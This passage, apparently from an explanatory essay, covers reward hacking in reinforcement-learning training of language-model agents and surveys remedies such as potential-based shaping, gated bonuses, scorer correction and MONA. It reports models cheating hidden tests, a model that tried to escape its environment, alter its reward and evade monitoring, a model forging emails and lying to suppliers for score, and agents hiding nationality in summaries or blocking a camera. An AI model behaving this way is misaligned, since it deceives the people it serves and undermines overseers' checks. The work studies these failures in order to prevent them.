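On SpecBench, by contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, though none eliminated the gap. Stronger and weaker models both came close to full marks on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests.

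These results don't refute Pan and colleagues, who trained agents on a faulty reward and studied how greater ability changed their behavior. SpecBench compares finished models without training them, so it doesn't isolate the effect of auxiliary rewards. A smaller gap may also reflect skill rather than honesty, since a stronger model is more likely to get the features working together. The strongest models also sometimes cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol did so too often for METR to measure its time horizon reliably.

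Studies disagree on whether more capable models are more prone to exploiting flawed rewards. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which exploits became more frequent as models became more capable, and spread to new tasks. Gadetsky and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed within 50 rounds under the label-based scorer, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version lasted several hundred. Model size made no difference to the loop in Çağatan and Zhao's boat race. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, the smaller model was more vulnerable. Training on the process score alone lowered its score on school arithmetic by 40 percentage points, but a 7-billion-parameter model scored 92% with either reward.

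The market-report example suggests why there may be no general rule about whether exploitation gets worse with ability. A more capable agent is more likely to finish the task, but it also collects sources faster, so the result depends on which improves faster. On a fixed task that an agent has nearly mastered, honest work may earn most of the available reward, as it probably did for the larger model on school arithmetic. On a longer task, the same agent may still find the exploit much easier than success. Premise 5 therefore requires only that agents keep meeting tasks on which cheating is the easier way to earn reward, even if exploitation doesn't increase with ability.

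### When the outcome is a proxy too

Agents also exploit outcome rewards, so removing every milestone and process score would still leave plenty of reward hacking. The compiler that looked up its answers, for example, would score just as well if the only reward were for passing the visible tests.

Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 environments that had allowed reward hacking. Xataka reports that in more demanding simulations, the model tried to break out of its restricted environment, change its own reward function and evade monitoring. Anthropic's production models did none of this in the same tests. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), which discusses the same work, describes the environments as automatically graded tasks, many of them faulty or impossible. The model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, behaved no worse than the ordinary version on requests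 unrelated to hacking or grading. It did misbehave on such requests when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see.

This weakens premise 5 as an argument specifically against auxiliary rewards. The outcome reward still looks safer for tasks whose answers a program can check reliably. The models that Gadetsky and colleagues trained on verified answers alone completed their runs without collapsing. Agrawal and colleagues' small model did far better with the outcome reward than with the process score. Formal mathematics comes closest to having a pure objective because it has proof checkers.

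In Vending-Bench 2, an open-ended test by Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, and its score is the bank balance at the end. Gemini 4 Argon came third. The Russian outlet iXBT reports in *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026) that the model got there partly by forging confirmation emails, lying to suppliers and refusing refunds for faulty goods. In one case, it reasoned that a refund would reduce the balance and therefore its score. The test scores only the outcome, with no milestones or process rewards, and the final balance leaves out most of what an owner would want from a manager.

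The same is true of a research paper judged by reviewers or a program judged by tests. Sorg and colleagues knew the objective reward, which was the number of worms eaten, so they could say that the best agent reward approaches it. For most long projects, the designer has only stand-ins for the objective reward, some given at the end and some along the way. An agent without limits would maximise whichever stand-in it was given, which can be disastrous in the model of Marklund and colleagues.

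A designer can bring the outcome score closer to the real objective by waiting longer before giving it. If a vending business were judged after five years, its score would reflect the customers it lost, and perhaps the lawsuits it faced, because it refused refunds. But each attempt would then take five years, and the agent would have to work out which of its many thousands of decisions had driven the customers away. The longer horizon therefore brings back the problem that auxiliary rewards were meant to solve.

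## Whether auxiliary rewards can be made safe or withdrawn

The market-report agent hoards sources because it keeps a point for each one whether or not it finishes the report. A developer can try to remove that incentive by deducting the points later, phasing them out, or awarding them only for good reports. The developer can also keep the reward but correct its scorer, or stop the agent from working towards later rewards at all.

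### Rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the best-known remedy, potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds a reward for each change in that score:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the added rewards come to

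$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears twice with opposite signs. If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. The agent has no influence over where it starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, the shaped reward and the objective reward are unhackable.

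In the market-report example, the potential could be the number of sources found so far, dropping to zero when the attempt ends. An agent that hoards ten sources gains 10 points along the way and loses all 10 at the end, so hoarding is worth nothing. An agent that writes the report gains and loses 3 points but keeps its 30% chance of the 10 points for acceptance, so writing is worth 3 points on average. Randløv and Alstrøm's cyclist would not have profited from riding in circles either, because it would have lost as many points riding away from the goal as it earned riding towards it.

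Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment. For example, rewarding each milestone only once stops an agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that such a bonus can still change which attempts score higher.

In practice, the potential can easily fail to be zero at the end. Training runs often cut attempts off at a time limit, and if the ten sources still count at that moment, the agent is again rewarded for hoarding. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that when a network learns the potential, training doesn't ensure a final value of zero, so the designer has to impose it. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately leaves potentials in place at the end of an episode, giving up the guarantee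 in exchange for faster learning.

Shaping also does not correct flaws in the reward it is added to. If that reward comes from tests that can be cheated, and cheating is the best policy before shaping, it is still the best policy afterward.

### What the guarantee costs

A policy-gradient method can credit each action with all the rewards that follow it. Without discounting, and with a final potential of zero, shaping changes the credit for the action at step $t$ to

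$$\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\left[r_k + \Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\right] = G_t - \Phi(s_t)$$

where $r_k$ is the objective reward at step $k$ and $G_t$ is the total objective reward from step $t$ onwards. The term $\Phi(s_t)$ depends only on the agent's situation before it acts, so it cannot favour one action over another. It is a baseline, like the group average that GRPO subtracts. A good baseline reduces noise, but it leaves the average update unchanged.

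If every attempt fails, $G_t$ is always zero. An agent that has found three sources then gets a credit of −3 for whatever it does next, whether that is starting the report or looking for a fourth source. The resulting updates cancel on average, so the agent doesn't learn which action is better. Algorithms that score each attempt with a single total do no better, because shaping adds the same $-\Phi(s_0)$ to every total and comparing totals within the group removes it. For these learners, potential-based shaping is safe but doesn't help when every attempt fails, which is when they need an auxiliary reward.

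Potential-based shaping can help learners that don't wait for the end of an attempt. Many algorithms keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the future reward from each action in each state, and update it using the estimate for the next state, a method called bootstrapping. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) proved that shaping has the same effect on such a learner as raising its initial Q-values by the potential $\Phi(s)$ and leaving the reward unchanged. The potential is in effect a first guess at how good each state is. A good guess saves a lot of learning, but if the initial values are too low, the time needed to find the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

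The ideal potential equals the best return available from each state. The average shaped reward is then zero for optimal actions and negative for all others, so an agent can act optimally by looking only one step ahead. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) builds on this property. Sorg and colleagues' leaf-evaluation scores guide short-sighted planners for a related reason. A plan that stops after three steps ends before later shaping rewards cancel the potential of its last state, so that potential still affects the plan's score.

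Language models trained with GRPO don't bootstrap, and careless shaping can harm them. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies agents that earned a shaping reward based on their own predictions. The potential did not return to zero at the end, and it depended on the policy, so the 1999 theorem did not apply. When every attempt in a group failed, the leftover potentials could account for most of the difference between attempts. GRPO usually divides rewards by their spread within the group. For a shaping weight $\lambda$ and a leftover potential $s_i$ in attempt $i$, the advantage is then roughly

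$$\frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda\bar{s}}{\lambda\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

where $\bar{s}$ and $\sigma_s$ are the group's average and spread. The weight cancels, so making the shaping reward a thousand times smaller barely changes the update. The agents collapsed into behaviour that was ideal for making accurate predictions and useless for the task.

### Bonuses that run out

A potential that depends only on the current state cannot reward an agent for learning something new. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, remove this restriction by treating everything the agent has experienced during training as part of its state. Problems described in this way are called Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes. The added reward keeps the same form, but its potential $\phi$ now depends on the whole history $h_t$:

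$$F(h_t) = \gamma\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

For example, the potential could be the number of different places the agent has ever visited. Lidayan and colleagues prove that such rewards are safe for a designer training a learning algorithm to do well across many environments, meaning that the best algorithm under the shaped reward is also the best under the objective.

Ordinary training produces a policy for one environment. In this setting, the potential must also never fall and must have an upper limit. Within an episode, the added rewards again reduce to the potential at the end. Because the potential can rise only a limited amount over all of training, for any chosen $\varepsilon$ there is a time after which it rises by less than $\varepsilon$. From then on, the best policy under the shaped reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best under the objective.

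Lidayan and colleagues tested this with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. When the potential was the number of different levers tried, the agent explored more at first and then settled on the rewarding lever. A conventional bonus for varied behaviour never ran out, so the agent kept switching between the rewarding lever and the others.

The same conditions rule out the well-known "noisy TV" exploit, in which an agent rewarded for surprising observations stays in front of a screen showing random images. Lidayan and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent when its model of the world reaches a new record for accuracy on a fixed set of examples, because random images cannot keep raising that record.

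In another test, an underpowered car had to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Rewarding its distance from the valley floor taught it to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Classic shaping based on the same distance was safe but did not speed up learning, possibly because the car lost reward each time it rolled back. Shaping with a potential based on the greatest distance reached so far, smoothed over time, got the car to the goal sooner and left no lasting exploit.

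The theorem doesn't specify how long "eventually" is. On an open-ended project with millions of new things to discover, the bonus might not run out before training ends. A temporary bonus also can't make up for an agent's permanent limits. Sorg and colleagues' short-sighted bird foraged well because its bonus for neglected actions kept renewing, and a bonus based on a bounded potential that never falls can't keep renewing.

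### Partial credit that the agent keeps

Progressive point matching rewards an agent for reaching intermediate results from a reference solution. It resembles potential-based shaping, except that Fu and colleagues deliberately let the agent keep its points after a failed attempt. A model that never succeeds can therefore still learn, but the 1999 guarantee for potential-based shaping no longer holds.

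Fu and colleagues instead prove that if some policy reaches the goal with probability 1, the best policies under the point reward are the same as those under the outcome reward. The segment rewards add up to the number of points held at the end, which is at most $n$, and reaching the goal earns all $n$. A policy can therefore average $n$ points only if it always reaches the goal.

A constructed counterexample, not from Fu and colleagues, shows what can happen when no such policy is available. In it, a task has ten points, the last of which is the goal, and the agent can learn only two policies.

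| Policy | What it does | Average points | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reaches the goal half the time and otherwise earns nothing | 5 | 50% |
| B | Always collects nine points and never finishes | 9 | 0% |

B earns more points on average, although A does better on the objective. To earn more points on average than B, A would have to succeed more than 90% of the time, or more than 99% if the task had 100 points and B collected 99. Adding a separate outcome reward worth $w$ points reverses the ranking when $5 + 0.5w > 9$, so $w$ must exceed 8. As in the market-report example, $w$ would have to be far larger if A rarely succeeded.

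The theorem is still correct. On a mathematics problem, some policy writes the right answer every time and would score 10. But a limited learner may be unable to reach that policy, and the theorem doesn't cover how the point reward ranks the policies the learner can reach. Where success depends on chance, as when a client decides whether to accept a report, there may be no policy that always succeeds.

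The example is extreme because A's failures earn nothing. If they earned more than eight points on average, A would score higher than B. On many problems, an agent that nearly reaches the answer has already collected most of the points. Training on points raised success rates in Fu and colleagues' experiments, so this kind of conflict evidently didn't outweigh the benefit there.

### Taking the reward away

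An auxiliary reward can also be temporary. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) mentions shrinking the auxiliary reward's weight to zero as another way to preserve the best policy. Once the weight is zero, only the objective reward counts, and the agent no longer gains anything from the exploit.

Moonshot did this with the two smaller rewards for Kimi K2.5's orchestrator, the model that divides the work. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives the full reward as

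$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term scores the final result, and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ fell to zero during training. Moonshot added $r_{\text{parallel}}$, a reward for starting helpers, because the orchestrator tended to revert to using a single agent. The orchestrator could exploit that reward by starting many helpers without dividing the work sensibly, so Moonshot added $r_{\text{finish}}$, a reward for subtasks the helpers completed.

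Parallel work remained useful after these rewards were withdrawn because Moonshot chose training tasks that were hard for one agent to finish within its limits. Moonshot also limited the number of critical steps, which counts only the longest-running helper at each stage. Three helpers running in parallel for 10, 12 and 20 steps add 20 critical steps, while one agent doing the same work in sequence would need 42. The technical report shows that accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together during training. This suggests that the temporary rewards introduced a useful habit, which the task then sustained. The result doesn't show whether a harmful habit would disappear once its reward was withdrawn.

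A harmful habit fades only if the agent sometimes acts without it and earns more reward when it does. If the agent almost always follows the habit, most groups of attempts contain no alternative to learn from. A habit that doesn't affect the final result can last indefinitely.

Moonshot found a related problem when it trained models to keep their reasoning short. Models trained under rigid length limits often failed to benefit from extra room later and kept cutting their reasoning short on hard problems. These models had not been trained further without the limit. Moonshot addressed the problem by alternating between training periods with and without a limit, which shortened outputs by 25–30% with little effect on performance.

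The timing of withdrawal depends on how often the agent succeeds. If each source in the market-report example is worth $w$ points instead of 1, an honest attempt earns $3w + 10p$ on average, where $p$ is the chance of acceptance, and hoarding earns $10w$. Honest work pays more only when

$$w < \frac{10p}{7}$$

At a success rate of 30%, hoarding stops giving the higher reward once $w$ falls below 0.43. At one success in 1,000, $w$ has to fall below 0.0014, so hoarding gives the higher reward for almost the whole withdrawal. The agent may have stopped writing reports before $w$ gets that low.

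If the algorithm also divides rewards by their spread, lowering the auxiliary reward's weight may have little effect until the weight is almost zero, because the division cancels the weight in groups where every attempt fails. Kimi's algorithm avoids this problem because it subtracts the group's average without dividing by the spread.

Developers also have to repeat the withdrawal process when tasks get longer. An agent that no longer needs help at one length may almost never succeed at ten times that length, so its developer has to bring back the auxiliary reward or use a curriculum that lengthens tasks more gradually. A company that keeps lengthening its tasks may therefore always have some auxiliary reward in use, even if it eventually withdraws each one.

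### Paying only for good answers

An outcome gate pays the auxiliary reward only when the attempt also earns some of the objective reward. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LexiHorizon*, used one to train an agent that searches the web. They wanted the agent to keep trying new search terms, but a plain reward for each search would have encouraged pointless ones. A language model grades the answer from 0 to 1, and the answer reward $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 0.9 times the grade. The bonus for effort is

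$$R_{\text{effort}} = \min(0.005\,N_{\text{tool}},\; 0.15)\,R_{\text{acc}}$$

where $N_{\text{tool}}$ is the number of times the agent used a tool. A wrong answer earns no bonus, and the bonus stops growing after 30 uses, at 15% of the answer reward. A half-correct answer with the full bonus earns about 0.52, less than the 0.675 for a mostly correct answer with no bonus.

The cap also limits how much answer reward the agent can give up for the bonus. Leaving aside the separate penalties for repetition and bad formatting, the best policy under the combined reward must earn at least $1/1.15$, or 87%, of the highest possible answer reward, because below that even the full bonus could not make up the difference. This limit holds however long the task is, but it assumes that the grader is right, since a wrong answer that the grader accepts also earns the bonus.

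The resulting 9-billion-parameter model scored higher than its starting point on all three tests of web research, rising from 51.1% to 59.8%, from 32.0% to 35.9% and from 36.4% to 38.5%. Nong and colleagues did not test the model without the gated bonus, so the bonus's share of the improvement is unknown. The bonus was not enough by itself. With the same bonus, the model's reward hardly rose during training when old search results stayed in its working memory. The final model used tools about 55 times per question on average, well beyond the point where the bonus stops growing, so it was probably not searching just to collect the bonus.

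When every attempt fails, the gate keeps the bonus at zero, so the bonus cannot help an agent reach its first success. It can still encourage better habits in an agent that sometimes succeeds.

### Correcting the scorer

Developers can also look for the scorer's mistakes before the agent exploits them. They usually ask experts to check a sample of the current model's outputs, but this tends to miss mistakes that affect only rare outputs, which training can then make common. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) instead choose the sample with a method called envelope sampling.

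Let $\pi$ be the starting model, and let $\pi_f$ be the model that results from training it on a reward $f$. The method considers a whole set $\mathcal{F}$ of rewards close to the current scorer, and gives each output $x$ the highest probability that any of the resulting models would give it:

$$\bar{\pi}(x) = \max_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \pi_f(x)$$

Developers scale these values to add up to 1, then use them as probabilities for drawing outputs for experts to label. An output that is rare now but would become common after training has a good chance of being drawn. Developers use the labels to correct the scorer, then train with the corrected scorer.

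Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that the trained model falls short of one trained on the true reward by at most an amount proportional to the corrected scorer's remaining error on the sampled distribution, measured as a variance. The bound requires both the true reward and the corrected scorer to lie in $\mathcal{F}$, so the original scorer must already be fairly close to the true reward. The researchers acknowledge that this usually cannot be verified.

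The researchers tested the method on a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote medical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The scorer rewarded complete notes, including ones that invented plausible vital signs such as blood pressure. In each case, they used eight labelled notes to rewrite the scorer's instructions.

| Training | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
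| None | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Scorer corrected with ordinary samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Scorer corrected with envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the exploit, but quality was barely higher than the untrained model's. The labels and quality scores came from a stronger language model, not physicians, so the results measure only agreement with that model.

In a second test, a model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief, and the scorer rewarded agreement with the user. The untrained model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimising for the uncorrected scorer raised this to 37.7%. With 256 ordinary labels the error rate was still above 33%, but with 256 envelope labels it fell to 2.1%. The setting was unusually simple. Each question had only two possible answers, and the researchers calculated the effect of training exactly instead of training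 the model.

The practical version of the method first trains a model on the flawed scorer, then draws samples from that model once it exploits the flaws. On long tasks, this requires an extra training run, and an expert may have to review weeks of work for each label. If a later model finds an exploit far outside $\mathcal{F}$, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Some exploits need several steps, such as first weakening a test and then passing it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that removes the incentive for them even when nobody can detect them. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come later. Under MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", the agent at step $i$ maximises only

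$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer considers promising. If the agent weakens a test now to get more reward later, it gains nothing unless the overseer approves of the weaker test.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same step rewards for both. In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, and it earned high rewards but did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but did better on the separate tests.

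In another experiment, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from its own summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. The ordinarily trained model learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. The MONA model did not, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality.

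A third experiment varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised (its horizon). In a small grid world, the agent earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera was meant to end the episode after the first block. With a long horizon, the agent learned to obstruct the camera and push in a second block. With a short horizon, it behaved as intended if the overseer's judgements were good. When the judgements were noisy, it needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons allowed the agent to do the task without learning the exploit.

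The protection disappears if approval depends on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how well a fixed copy of the model completed the loan task, the agent again learned to signal nationality in its summaries. MONA also cannot prevent an exploit that fits into one step, such as writing code that stores the expected answers. Agents trained with it miss good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, that looked like a mistake to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. In 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' exploits.

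MONA treats the outcome as the dangerous part and relies on an auxiliary reward. The usual advice is to rely on the outcome, because agents can exploit auxiliary rewards. MONA's approach also makes credit assignment easier, since the agent gets feedback on each step without waiting for the end. But both experiments with language models lasted only two steps, so an overseer could judge the first step fairly easily. On a year-long project, the overseer would have to judge in the first month which steps will matter in the twelfth.
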